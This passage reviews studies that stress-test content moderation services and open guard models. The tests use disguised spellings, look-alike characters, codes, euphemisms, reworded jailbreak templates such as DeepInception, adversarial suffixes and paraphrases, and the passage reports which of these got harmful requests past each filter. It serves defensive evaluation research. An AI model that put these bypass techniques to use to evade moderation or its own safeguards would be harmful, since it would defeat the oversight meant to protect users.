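Before changing anything, Wang and colleagues ran the original harmful sentences through each system and discarded those that it failed to flag. The remaining sentences were the seeds for that system. The error finding rate is the share of follow-up inputs made from these seeds that the system then labels as harmless:

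error finding rate = misclassified follow-ups / generated follow-ups.

If a service blocks 1,000 harmful sentences and then passes 600 of the changed versions, its error finding rate is 60%.

The filtering is reasonable, since a disguise can't cause a miss that happens without it. But the resulting rate leaves out the many harmful sentences that the system missed even without a disguise. For each system, the table compares the share of undisguised harmful sentences it missed, calculated from the study's counts, with the highest error finding rate that any single relation reached on the rest.

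| System | Content | Harmful sentences | Missed unchanged | Highest error finding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | Abuse | 1,633 | 20% | 83.9% |
| Google Perspective | Pornography | 537 | 69% | 51.6% |
| Baidu | Abuse | 1,515 | 35% | 38.0% |
| Baidu | Pornography | 258 | 41% | 42.4% |
| Baidu | Spam | 1,000 | 72% | 52.2% |
| Huawei | Abuse | 1,515 | 61% | 77.4% |
| Huawei | Pornography | 258 | 45% | 49.3% |
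| Huawei | Spam | 1,000 | 71% | 82.5% |
| Research model | Abuse | 1,633 | 60% | 91.2% |
| Research model | Spam | 746 | 10% | 87.0% |

The paper's abstract gives Baidu's highest rate as 51%, but its detailed results include one of 52.2%.

How much the generated tests added varies by row. Perspective missed 327 abusive sentences in their original form, and the most effective relation got about 1,100 more past it, which testing on the labelled collection alone would not have revealed. The ordinary test was more informative for Baidu's spam filter, where the original collection produced 720 misses and the most effective relation added only about 146.

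Filtering also makes the services hard to compare. Baidu and Huawei were given the same 1,515 abusive sentences, but each service's rate is based only on the ones it caught, 985 for Baidu and 598 for Huawei. The two groups of seeds may differ in difficulty. Perspective's rate also depends on the score a tester chooses as the threshold for toxicity, which *MTTM* doesn't give.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), a later audit, measured the errors on unchanged text that seed filtering leaves out, both missed hate speech and wrongly flagged harmless text. It used more than five million queries, sent to five commercial services in 2024. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of mostly indirect hate speech, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the others. Another Google product, the Natural Language API, had the opposite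 problem, flagging 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of which were harmless. A service that flags nearly everything would get an excellent error finding rate.

### Large differences between relations

The highest rates in the abstract come from the most effective relation for each system, and most relations produced lower rates. For abuse, Perspective's rates ranged from 19.4% for look-alike characters to 83.9% for abbreviations. No system failed any test of the relation that replaces neighbouring letters with one similar-looking letter, and the study left this relation out of its main results.

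Inserting spaces into words never worked against Baidu or Huawei, but it got 68.2% of the abusive seeds past Perspective. Adding symbols also never worked against Baidu, and it worked on at most 2.2% of seeds against Huawei. This is probably because both services normalise text, converting unusual spellings and characters to a standard form before the classifier reads them. Wang and colleagues point to a Baidu patent that describes removing odd symbols and restoring altered characters. When the added characters were ordinary letters, which a program can't simply delete, the success rate for abusive seeds rose from 0% to 12.1% against Baidu and from 2.2% to 56.2% against Huawei.

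Differences in failure rate between kinds of disguise are more useful to a developer than the maximum rate. A team whose filter fails on added symbols but not on abbreviations knows which part to repair. A fixed collection of prompts could provide the same information only if somebody had labelled them by kind of disguise and included enough of each.

Google had already found the same weakness in its own tests. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes a newer model that reads text character by character. Google tested several models, none of which it had trained on disguised text. It disguised between 0% and 50% of the characters in a set of comments, and every model got worse as the percentage rose.

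The results also depend on how much of each sentence the generator changes. When Wang and colleagues altered only half of the target words, the error finding rates fell substantially. Le and colleagues randomly inserted variants that real people had written, and Perspective's precision fell from 0.95 to 0.82. The measures differ, but this effect is much milder than most of those reported in *MTTM*, which suggests that ordinary users disguise words less effectively than a program that alters every target word at once.

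### Whether the disguised text was still harmful

To check that the changed text was still harmful, Wang and colleagues generated 1,100 sentences, 100 for each relation, and asked two annotators to rate their toxicity and realism from 1 to 5. The mean rating was 4.51 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism. The annotators saw one sentence at a time in shuffled order, which made it harder to use an original sentence to interpret its garbled copy.

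These are good scores, but the study reports only the overall means, which could hide one bad relation. If ten relations averaged 4.86 and the eleventh scored 1 because it made every sentence harmless, the overall mean would still be 4.51. Abbreviation is the obvious candidate because it produced the highest rates for all three commercial services and is also the relation most likely to produce unreadable text.

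The check also sampled from all the generated sentences rather than from the failures, so it didn't directly measure how many failures were real. Sentences that are no longer harmful are overrepresented among the apparent failures. Suppose 10% of the follow-ups are harmless and the service passes all of them. If its error finding rate is 20%, half of its failures are false alarms. If the rate is 80%, only an eighth are, so the problem is worst for the services that perform best. Terragni's group, by contrast, examined the violations.

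### Retraining on the failures

Wang and colleagues next trained BERT, a small open language model that developers often adapt into classifiers, to detect abuse in tweets. They then picked 300 generated sentences that fooled it, labelled them toxic, added them to the training data and retrained it. The error finding rate for look-alike characters fell from 71.3% to 0%, and the rate was at most 5.9% for every relation. Accuracy on the original test tweets fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

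The retest may overstate the repair, because it used the same relations that had supplied the 300 failures and apparently the same target words. The look-alike relation seems to give each word one fixed altered spelling, so 20 target words yield only about 20 new strings, and the model could have seen all of them in training. A rate of 0% may therefore show only that the model memorised them. A better test would train the model on failures from some relations and retest it on others.

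A second problem is that all 300 added sentences were toxic, so the model could have learned to label any disguised text as toxic. Its accuracy on ordinary tweets wouldn't reveal this, because few of them contain deliberate disguises. Wang and colleagues needed a control set of harmless tweets with the same changes, but the study had none.

Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*, dealt with both problems. They built a collection of about 38,000 texts covering nine kinds of change, and altered the harmless texts in the same way as the toxic ones so that detectors couldn't treat the alteration itself as a sign of toxicity. Detectors they trained on one kind of change did well on that kind but poorly on kinds they hadn't seen. The collection is deliberately hard, since it keeps only texts that had already fooled a detector. Even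 so, the result gives strong reason to doubt that 300 failures from known relations would protect a filter against a new disguise.

### A comparison that mixes two models

Wang and colleagues also claim that *MTTM* finds more errors than adversarial attacks, which are programs that repeatedly query a model to find a change to its input that fools it. They compare the rates of two well-known attacks, 65.0% and 47.8%, with the rates above 85% that most of their own relations reached.

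The figures seem to come from different models. The rates above 85% belong to HateXplain, a research model that the group had downloaded. The attacks targeted what the paper calls "our BERT-based abusive detection model", which is apparently the one that the group trained itself. Before retraining, no single relation reached 85% on that model. The highest rate was 76.2%, and the average was 56.4%, which lies between the two attacks. Four of the eleven figures beat the stronger attack. (There are eleven because the study splits added characters into two versions and omits the relation that never worked.)

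If that reading is right, the relations were about as effective as the attacks. A metamorphic test needs only one query for each follow-up, while the attacks took roughly 70 and 600 times as long to run. Unlike a list of successful attacks, the relations also give a tester readable categories of failure.

### Text inside images

People also avoid text filters by posting a picture of the text. For the image study, Wang and colleagues collected 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram and the Chinese platforms Sina Weibo and Baidu Tieba. Annotators found 240 that were toxic and deliberately disguised, and the group derived 21 metamorphic relations from them. Some change the lettering, some rearrange the words in the image, and others alter the whole image, for example by blurring it.

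Many of these relations have little evidence from real users. Scribbling over the text accounted for 46.3% of the disguised images, but seven relations are based on one image each. The rarer disguises were often more effective. Scribbling got only 6% of abusive images past Google's image service, while a change to the lettering that appeared in only one of the 240 images got 100% of abusive images past it.

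Google's average failure rate for abuse is 56% when all 21 relations count equally. Weighting each relation by how often real users chose it lowers the average to 35%. The same weighting raises Perspective's average in the text study from 50% to 61%, because the common sound-alikes and abbreviations worked well as disguises. Counting the disguises that people actually use is therefore worthwhile, but a study has to apply the counts to its results as well as to its choice of relations.

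The group tested image services from Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, in the versions current on March 1, 2023. It also built a research system that extracts the text from an image and then classifies it. The share of abusive images that got past moderation ranged from 0% to 100%, often for the same change. One change to the image's angle got every abusive image past Baidu's service and none past Google's. Every rate for a single relation is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that each was based on about 50 images.

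It is hard to know how many of these failures the disguises caused. Wang and colleagues filtered the seeds as sentences and then turned them into pictures, without first checking that each service caught an undisguised picture of the same sentence. A failure could therefore mean that the service reads text in images poorly even without a disguise. The group also tested the services on 150 toxic images from the internet, and they caught 97.8% on average, so they worked in general. But those images weren't undisguised pictures of the seed sentences, so this test can't separate the effect of the disguise from the effect of using an image.

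Twenty crowd workers rated 210 generated images, ten for each relation, and gave mean scores of 4.46 for toxicity and 4.05 for realism. Even so, some of the relations only loosely preserve meaning. For example, according to the study, people find mirrored text hard to read and may have to flip the image back with editing software.

Retraining was less successful than with text. After the group added 1,000 failures to the training data for both stages of the research system, between 4% and 36% of the disguised images still got through, depending on the relation. Mirrored text got through most often. As before, the retest used relations that had supplied the training examples.

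*Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (Wang, 2023) combined text, images, audio and video in single test inputs and ran them on five commercial services and two research models.

### Speech

Wang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to recordings in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025). They gathered 2,000 altered clips, mostly from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok, and kept 1,603 after checks by 20 annotators. They then defined 14 relations, which change the sound (its speed, pitch or echo, for example) or the speaker's pronunciation. The link to real users is weaker than in the earlier studies because the group made some of the clips by converting text messages to speech, drew partly on earlier research for its relations, and doesn't report how often each type of alteration occurred.

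The tests covered two English-language services (Gladia and AssemblyAI), three Chinese-language services (Baidu, Tencent and Nextdata) and a research model. In the abstract, error finding rates are "up to" 38.6% for Gladia and 51.1% for Tencent, but in the results section the same figures are averages. The rate for a single metamorphic relation reached 96.7% for Gladia and 100% for Tencent. Services again differed sharply. One change to the sound got every spam clip past Baidu, while the same change got no more than 6.8% of abusive or pornographic clips past AssemblyAI.

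Most of these services seem to transcribe the speech and then classify the transcript, so many failures probably occur during transcription. If the transcript is wrong, even a perfect text classifier will pass the clip. The research system for images has the same weakness, because it must first read the words in the picture. A tester who could see the transcript would know whether to improve the speech recognition or the classifier, but a commercial service may return only a label.

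The study used few seeds, between 33 and 99 for each combination of service and content. Some percentages don't match the published seed counts. For example, the study lists 33 spam seeds for Tencent, but rates such as 7.7% and 23.1% are impossible with 33 clips. They would fit 13 clips, in which case one more failure would change the rate by nearly eight percentage points.

In a larger validity check, three annotators rated 2,000 pairs of clips out of about 22,000 and gave mean scores of 4.91 for toxicity, 4.29 for how recognisable the speech was and 4.07 for realism.

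The audio study improves on its predecessors by including harmless clips with the same changes in its retraining test. After retraining, the model misclassified at most 10% of these, compared with at most 5% before. This suggests that it didn't simply learn to block altered audio, though there were only about 20 harmless clips for most relations. According to the abstract, retraining reduced the error finding rate to "nearly 0%". Most figures fell to 10% or less, but the model still missed 40% of insults altered in one of these ways.

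Metamorphic testing looks weaker in the comparison with adversarial attacks, which is probably also the fairer comparison. On the English research model, the metamorphic relations had an average error finding rate of 57.2%. Two attacks with full access to the model's internals reached 79.1% and 90.5%. Two others that could only query the model reached 35.0% and 10.5%, but Wang and colleagues had limited them to ten rounds of trial and error. Metamorphic testing is therefore most useful to an outside tester who can make only a few queries. A developer who can inspect the model has stronger methods for finding its worst failures.

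### What became of the services

Perspective, the best known of the tested services, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will close on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another product. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

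Nobody will be able to repeat the Perspective tests after that date, and it was already difficult. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and found that Jigsaw had retrained the model without letting users select an earlier version. When other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. This change is as large as many of the effects in *MTTM*, even though the prompts themselves had not been altered. Anyone comparing error finding rates from different dates would therefore have been comparing different models.

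Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the opening part of a long text, which its published documentation doesn't mention. This could explain some of Perspective's failures when *MTTM* surrounded harmful sentences with harmless ones. If so, the relation revealed a real bypass, but one caused by the cut-off rather than by how the model classified the text.

Before the shutdown, the same team released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The archive will let researchers check how the service scored those texts, but it can't replace the service for metamorphic testing, which needs scores for newly generated follow-up inputs.

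Azure Content Moderator, the Microsoft service in the image study, is closing too. Microsoft deprecated it in February 2024 and will retire it on March 15, 2027, in favour of Azure AI Content Safety. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the old service had a built-in list of terms and classified only English, while the new one has no built-in list, relies on language and vision models, and supports several languages. A disguise that got past the old service might not get past the new one, and the new one may have weaknesses that the old relations don't cover.

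## Spelling and wording changes tested on fifteen guard models

Downloadable guard models are easier to study than commercial moderation services because a tester can keep a copy and run the same version again later. In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested fifteen such models on misspelt, disguised and indirectly worded requests. They also made most of the same changes to a control set of harmless prompts.

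### Models, prompts and changes

Thirteen of the fifteen were guard models: four versions of IBM's Granite Guardian, four of Meta's Llama Guard, two Nvidia adaptations of Llama Guard, two sizes of Google's ShieldGemma, and MD-Judge, from academic researchers. The other two were Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model, with two different sets of instructions for judging safety. In February 2025, Llama Guard 3 8B accounted for 56% of all guard-model downloads from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models.

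The 100 unsafe prompts came from SimpleSafetyTests, a published collection of plainly dangerous requests. The control set contained 100 safe prompts. Most models did well on the unaltered prompts in both sets. Llama Guard 3 8B missed one unsafe prompt and blocked no safe ones, and each Granite Guardian model missed at most one and blocked at most three. The two ShieldGemma models were the weakest, missing 26 and 28 unsafe prompts.

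Four families of change altered a prompt's wording without adding anything to it: typing errors (five variants), disguised keywords (six), codes (three) and indirect wording, such as euphemism and metaphor (one). Bassani and Sanchez wrote the indirect versions by hand because they found that automatic rewriting often changed the meaning. In other tests they surrounded the request with extra text, such as templates that people share online for getting past a chatbot's safeguards.

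For each family with several variants, the "best" row counts a prompt as missed if at least one variant got past the guard, even if the guard caught the other four out of five misspellings. This is the right measure for an attacker who can try every variant, but it overstates the miss rate for someone who tries only one.

### Missed prompts

The table shows the percentage of unsafe prompts that the models missed, using the "best" row wherever there is one.

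| Change | Llama Guard 3 8B | Four Granite Guardian models | Other ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0–1% | 0–28% |
| Typing errors | 20% | 0–5% | 24–56% |
| Disguised keywords | 32% | 0–7% | 30–69% |
| Codes | 100% | 43–100% | 50–100% |
| Indirect wording | 32% | 3–9% | 21–51% |

(For disguised keywords, the paper's text gives Llama Guard 3 8B a rate of 30%. That is the figure for the neighbouring model in its table, so 32% is probably correct.)

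Single variants were much less effective than the "best" row suggests. Each kind of typing error got between 6% and 13% of the unsafe prompts past Llama Guard 3 8B. If those failures had been independent, at least one of the five variants would have worked on about 39% of the prompts. Only 20% got through, so the guard tended to miss the same prompts repeatedly. A developer could probably learn more by studying those twenty prompts than by adding a sixth kind of typing error.

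Indirect wording is the more worrying result because it needed only one attempt per prompt. A single rewording weakened Llama Guard 3 8B as much as the most effective of six disguises. Indirect wording is also harder to fix. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that cleaning up the input could reduce the problem with typing errors, but a spelling checker cannot turn a euphemism back into a plain request.

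An attacker with a copy of the model can fool it more often than any of these changes do. Bassani and Sanchez also used a program that uses the model's internals to find a meaningless string to add to the prompt. Adding a single token (a word or word fragment) fooled the fifteen models 44.5% of the time on average, and adding four fooled every model at least 81% of the time. IBM had reported training Granite Guardian on strings from the same method, yet four new tokens still got at least 93% of the prompts past each Granite model.

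### What the safe prompts revealed

Granite Guardian clearly performs best on spelling changes when only unsafe prompts are counted, but the ranking changes when the control set of safe prompts is included. The next table shows the percentages of unsafe prompts missed and of safe prompts blocked by one Granite model and Llama Guard 3 8B on single variants.

| Change | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B: missed | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B: blocked | Llama Guard 3 8B: missed | Llama Guard 3 8B: blocked |
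|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Wrong letters | 1% | 27% | 13% | 2% |
| Spaces inside words | 1% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Look-alike characters | 0% | 92% | 10% | 21% |
| First code | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Second code | 0% | 100% | 71% | 48% |

On prompts with look-alike characters, the four Granite models missed at most one unsafe prompt each, but they blocked between 92% and 99% of the safe ones. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B's two error rates averaged 46%, barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing. Llama Guard 3 8B missed more unsafe prompts, but its two error rates averaged 15.5%.

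Bassani and Sanchez conclude that the Granite models learned to treat disguised keywords as unsafe whatever the prompt meant. That explanation fits the results for look-alike characters but not for every disguise. When spaces were put inside words, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B missed one unsafe prompt and blocked no safe ones, so it could evidently still recognise harm. Models from other families also overreacted to look-alike characters, with one of Nvidia's blocking 49% of safe prompts and the smaller Llama Guard 3 blocking 43%.

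An operator might accept some of these false alarms, since few people have an innocent reason to write in look-alike characters. But everybody makes typing errors, and wrong letters alone caused the Granite models to block between 19% and 62% of safe prompts. The test put an error in every keyword, which is more than most people make, so the rates in ordinary use would presumably be lower.

The codes produced the most extreme results. With one code, the smallest Granite Guardian 3 model blocked all 200 prompts, safe and unsafe, while a larger model in the same family allowed all 200.

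The study has no safe prompts in indirect wording. Granite Guardian missed only 3–9% of the indirect unsafe prompts, and odd spelling can't explain that result. But without harmless euphemisms for comparison, the results can't show whether the models detected the harmful meaning or flagged indirect language in general. The safe prompts may also have been easy, since hardly any model blocked them in their original form. Bassani and Sanchez don't describe how they chose the safe prompts or whether these covered the same topics as the unsafe ones.

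### A published template and its rewording

A guard can also learn the text of a particular attack. DeepInception is a published template that places a request inside a fictional scene. Bassani and Sanchez tested it with five scenes, and the four Granite models missed at most 2% of the unsafe requests, even when only the most effective scene for each request was counted. But in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and scene, the models also blocked at least 92% of the safe requests placed in the template, which suggests that they were responding to the template.

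Bassani and Sanchez then rewrote the template but kept the logic of the original attack, and inserted the same 100 unsafe requests. The Granite models now missed 29%, 51%, 52% and 98% of them, again counting the best scene for each request.

If a curated red-team set had included DeepInception in its published form, all four models would have had nearly perfect scores on that attack, but those scores would have been almost no evidence of how well the models detect the same attack in other words. IBM reports that it trained Granite Guardian on adversarial attacks, though Bassani and Sanchez couldn't check whether DeepInception was among them. A generator that produced new wordings for every test would make it much harder for a guard to pass by recognising a familiar text.

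Memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The new wording probably also hides unsafe requests better, because misses rose even on models that had already missed many requests in the original template. The first Llama Guard, for example, went from missing 80% to missing 100%. Bassani and Sanchez write that the new wording was more effective against every model, but by the "best" measure Llama Guard 2 improved, from 90% missed to 81%. They also suspect that ShieldGemma had seen the original template, because its misses rose from about 30% to more than 80%. The case for memorisation is weaker for ShieldGemma, however, because it blocked none of the safe requests in the original template. Testing safe requests in the new template would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study reports only unsafe ones.

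A larger test used 84 templates from online forums. For nine of the fifteen models, every unsafe request got through in at least one template. MD-Judge caught every unsafe request in every template, but it also blocked 89% of the safe requests. Some of those blocks may be correct, because a template that tells a chatbot to ignore its rules can be objectionable whatever request it contains. Results on safe requests are therefore harder to interpret when the change itself adds something suspicious.

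Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, also looked for memorisation by comparing ten guard models on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Granite Guardian 3.3 8B fell from 84.8% to 46.9%, while the older Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. However, the new prompts made different requests from the published ones, and Young accepts that the drops don't prove that the models had trained on the benchmarks. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one new prompt, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a company's supplier database, and a guard that allows this may be right. The reworded template is a better test of memorisation because the requests stayed the same.

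### How far the results reach

With only 100 unsafe prompts, a miss rate of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%, so small differences between models mean little. The prompts were also unusually blunt, and Bassani and Sanchez warn that a guard that did well on them might do worse on subtler requests. They tested only English prompts and no commercial services, and the largest model had about 9 billion parameters. They have also withheld their materials until developers fix the weaknesses, so others cannot yet check which altered prompts were still harmful.

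The main model may still refuse a harmful prompt that gets past a guard, and Bassani and Sanchez didn't measure whether it did.

### Indirect wording and newer guards

Karne (2026) measured both in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. The study used 647 harmful requests from three published collections, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Karne set each threshold so that the guard blocked 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts, then counted how many of the harmful requests it flagged.

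| Guard model | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 59% | 74% | 76% |

The weakness therefore persists in newer guards, including gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's large open guard model. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 85% of the indirect requests here, compared with 32% in the earlier study. The two studies used different prompts and thresholds, and some requests are more indirect than others, so neither figure is the model's true miss rate for indirect language.

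Karne's main model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, had the same weakness as the guards. It answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones, counting a request as answered if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version but answered a softer one. The best guard let through 153 of these and the worst 321. Two automatic graders agreed that the model gave at least one harmful answer to 297 of the 344. A main model that refuses dangerous requests therefore adds less protection than it seems to, because it tends to fail on the same wordings as the guard.

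Karne also found evidence of the cause. Subtracting Qwen3Guard's internal activity on indirect requests from its activity on blunt ones gives a direction that represents bluntness. Karne added this direction to the guard's activity while it processed indirect requests that the main model had answered. The guard then flagged 100% of them, up from 26%, although their text was unchanged. A direction calculated only from harmless requests worked nearly as well, so the guard was treating blunt wording itself as a sign of harm.

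Training Qwen3Guard on all three versions of harmful requests raised the share of answered requests it caught from 24% to 98%, but it then blocked more harmless text. Adding harmless requests at every level of bluntness to the training data removed the false alarms on indirect wording. The final version, trained on both harmful and harmless requests, caught 89%.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, suggest that Llama Guard 4 relies on keywords too, because it missed 18.9% of harm in explicit categories and 83.0% in implicit ones. This explanation doesn't fit their detailed results well, because the model missed 88% of profanity, the easiest category to find by keyword. It may have a narrower definition of harm than the benchmark, which counts swearing as unsafe.

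### Spelling changes and newer guards

Newer guards handle odd spelling better, at least in one large Russian test. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compared a new small guard with fourteen others on harmful and harmless requests, each in its original form and with eight kinds of change. Qwen3Guard 8B missed 8% of the original harmful requests and 15% of the altered ones, while its false positive rate rose only from 3% to 5%.

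Twelve of the fifteen guards missed more harmful requests after the changes. The three exceptions were all versions of Llama Guard, and all three also blocked more harmless requests. Llama Guard 4 missed 38% of the original harmful requests and 16% of the altered ones, but its false positive rate rose from 7% to 24%. Part of that rise may come from the test, because the unaltered set included many harmless requests that had no altered version. Still, the change in both rates resembles Granite Guardian's response to look-alike characters.

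Altered spelling also causes both kinds of error in Chinese. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested twelve language models as moderators and found that changes to the characters reduced accuracy by 6.1 percentage points and increased the share of benign texts flagged as harmful by 5.6 points. The problem also affects probes, which are simple classifiers that read a main model's internal activity. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that about three ordinary typing slips per text made probes less reliable.

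Large benchmarks can hide this problem even when they include many attacks. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on nearly 2,000 prompts that included ten attack strategies. The best, PolyGuard 8B, had an F1 score of 91%. But the safe prompts came from ordinary conversations and didn't contain the same attacks, so a guard could have scored well partly by recognising the attack format.

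Oblakov and colleagues did train on altered text of both kinds, but their guard still blocked 26% of harmless requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout, an easy mistake for anyone who switches between Russian and English, and 17% of those in capital letters. It also missed 31% of harmful requests in an informal style that it hadn't seen in training. They tried six rounds of extra training data and one change of training method. Changes that helped the guard catch more of the altered harmful requests tended to make it block more of the altered harmless ones, and vice versa. They tested only a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger one might not have this trade-off.

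## Paraphrases tested on six guard models

A chatbot rarely words an answer the same way twice, so a guardrail that checks its replies should give every wording the same label. Pinneri and Louizos, of Qualcomm's AI research group, tested whether six guard models do this: Llama Guard 3 (1 and 8 billion parameters), Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 and 8 billion), and ShieldGemma (2 and 9 billion). They then trained the models to score paraphrases alike.

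### The label flip rate

The prompts came from ToxiGen, the hate-speech collection that Hartmann's team also used in their audit of Perspective. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model from Alibaba, wrote a reply to each prompt and reworded the reply in several ways. The same model then judged whether each rewording kept the meaning, and the study dropped those that did not.

Each guard gave every remaining text a safety score p between 0 and 1. A higher score means safer, the reverse of the harm score g(x) used earlier. The guard labels a reply safe if p ≥ 0.5. The label flip rate is the share of replies with at least one paraphrase that gets the opposite label. The rate therefore grows with the number of paraphrases, just as Bassani and Sanchez's "best" miss rates grow with the number of variants.

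Pinneri and Louizos sorted the replies into three bins by the score each received in its original wording: confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25), ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) and confidently safe (0.75 to 1). Flips in the ambiguous bin are unsurprising because a small change in score can cross the threshold, but a flip from either of the other bins requires a change of at least 0.25.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
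|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

### How many replies were in each bin

The high rates in the first column probably rest on very few replies. The study doesn't give the bin sizes, but the percentages allow a good guess. Granite Guardian 2B's rate, 35.71% before rounding, equals 5/14, and ShieldGemma 2B's 53.12% equals 17/32. Larger counts, such as 10 of 28, would give the same figures. However, the study also reports flip rates for all the replies that each guard scored below 0.5, and all six of those percentages equal fractions with denominators under 60, such as 13/22 for Llama Guard 3 8B and 47/59 for Granite Guardian 8B. Only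 about one in nine two-decimal percentages equals such a fraction, so six out of six is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The confidently safe bins were much larger. Granite Guardian 8B's rate of 0.06% can't come from fewer than about 1,540 replies.

If Granite Guardian 2B's rate really is 5 out of 14, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 61%, which is so wide that the differences between guards in that column mean little. The small rates in the last column may represent more flips. For the same guard, 0.77% of 1,500 replies is about 12 flips.

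Noisy scores alone would produce some of the gap between the bins. When nearly all replies score as safe, a very low score is more likely than most to result from unlucky wording, in which case most rewordings of the reply will score higher.

### Flips in known refusals

The replies in the three bins had no human labels, so a change from unsafe to safe could be either a bypass or the correction of a false alarm. In the study's opening example, a guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41. Both are harmless refusals, so the unsafe label on the second was a false alarm.

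A smaller test avoided this uncertainty by using refusals that people had written in different styles and checked. The guards scored them as replies to many prompts. A refusal is safe whatever the user asked, so the right label is known. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" an average score of 0.962, so it labelled this reply unsafe for at most about 8% of the prompts. But for at least one prompt, it scored the sentence 0.98 lower than a standard refusal, a severe false alarm that a bad automatic paraphrase can't explain.

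### Training a guard to agree with itself

To reduce the flips, Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard on sets of paraphrases without any human labels. They chose the sets partly by how much the guard's scores varied, then repeated four steps:

1. The guard scores the n paraphrases in a set, giving p₁, …, pₙ.
2. A formula combines these scores into one target, p̂.
3. The L1 loss measures the average distance from the target: (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.
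4. The training program adjusts a small number of added weights to reduce the loss, leaving the original weights alone.

A guard can reduce this loss to zero by giving every text the same score, because every score then equals the target. *MUSCLE* (2020) had already described this problem in image classifiers, where a network makes the same prediction for every input. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model that answers questions about medical images answered "Yes" to every question after one pass through the training data with only a consistency loss.

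The guards drifted part of the way when the target was the mean score. Suppose that five paraphrases score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. The guard labels three of them unsafe, but their mean is 0.58, so training pulls all five towards a score that counts as safe. Such cases were likely because most replies scored near 1 and a low score would often have high ones around it. After training on the mean, some guards placed no replies in the confidently unsafe bin. Their flip rates were low, but accuracy on BeaverTails, a collection of replies with human safety labels, fell by an average of 0.7% for the larger guards and 1.3% for the smaller ones. The confidently safe bin also seems to have emptied for at least one smaller guard, which suggests that the scores had gathered in the middle.

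Pinneri and Louizos therefore designed a "skew-aware" target. They first convert each score to log-odds, z = log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out scores close to 0 or 1, then use the quartiles to check whether the scores have a long tail on one side. The target is the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few score much less safe, and the 40th, which leans slightly towards "unsafe", if the scores are roughly symmetric. In the example above, the two high scores form a tail, so the target is 0.35 and training pushes all five paraphrases towards "unsafe".

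The skew-aware target changes the direction of the drift, but a constant score still has a loss of zero. Adding human labels to the loss removes that solution, and doing so prevented the collapse in the medical model. *reWordBench* (2025) used the same approach for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. If r(y) is the model's score for an answer y, ỹ is a paraphrase of y and s is the correct score, the loss is

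(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(ỹ))²,

where α sets the importance of consistency. A constant score makes the second term zero but not the first. Reward models trained in this way also became more robust to changes other than paraphrase.

### Flip rates after training

With the skew-aware target, the average flip rate fell for all six guards and accuracy rose for five.

| Guard model | Average flip rate, before | After | BeaverTails accuracy, before | After |
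|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
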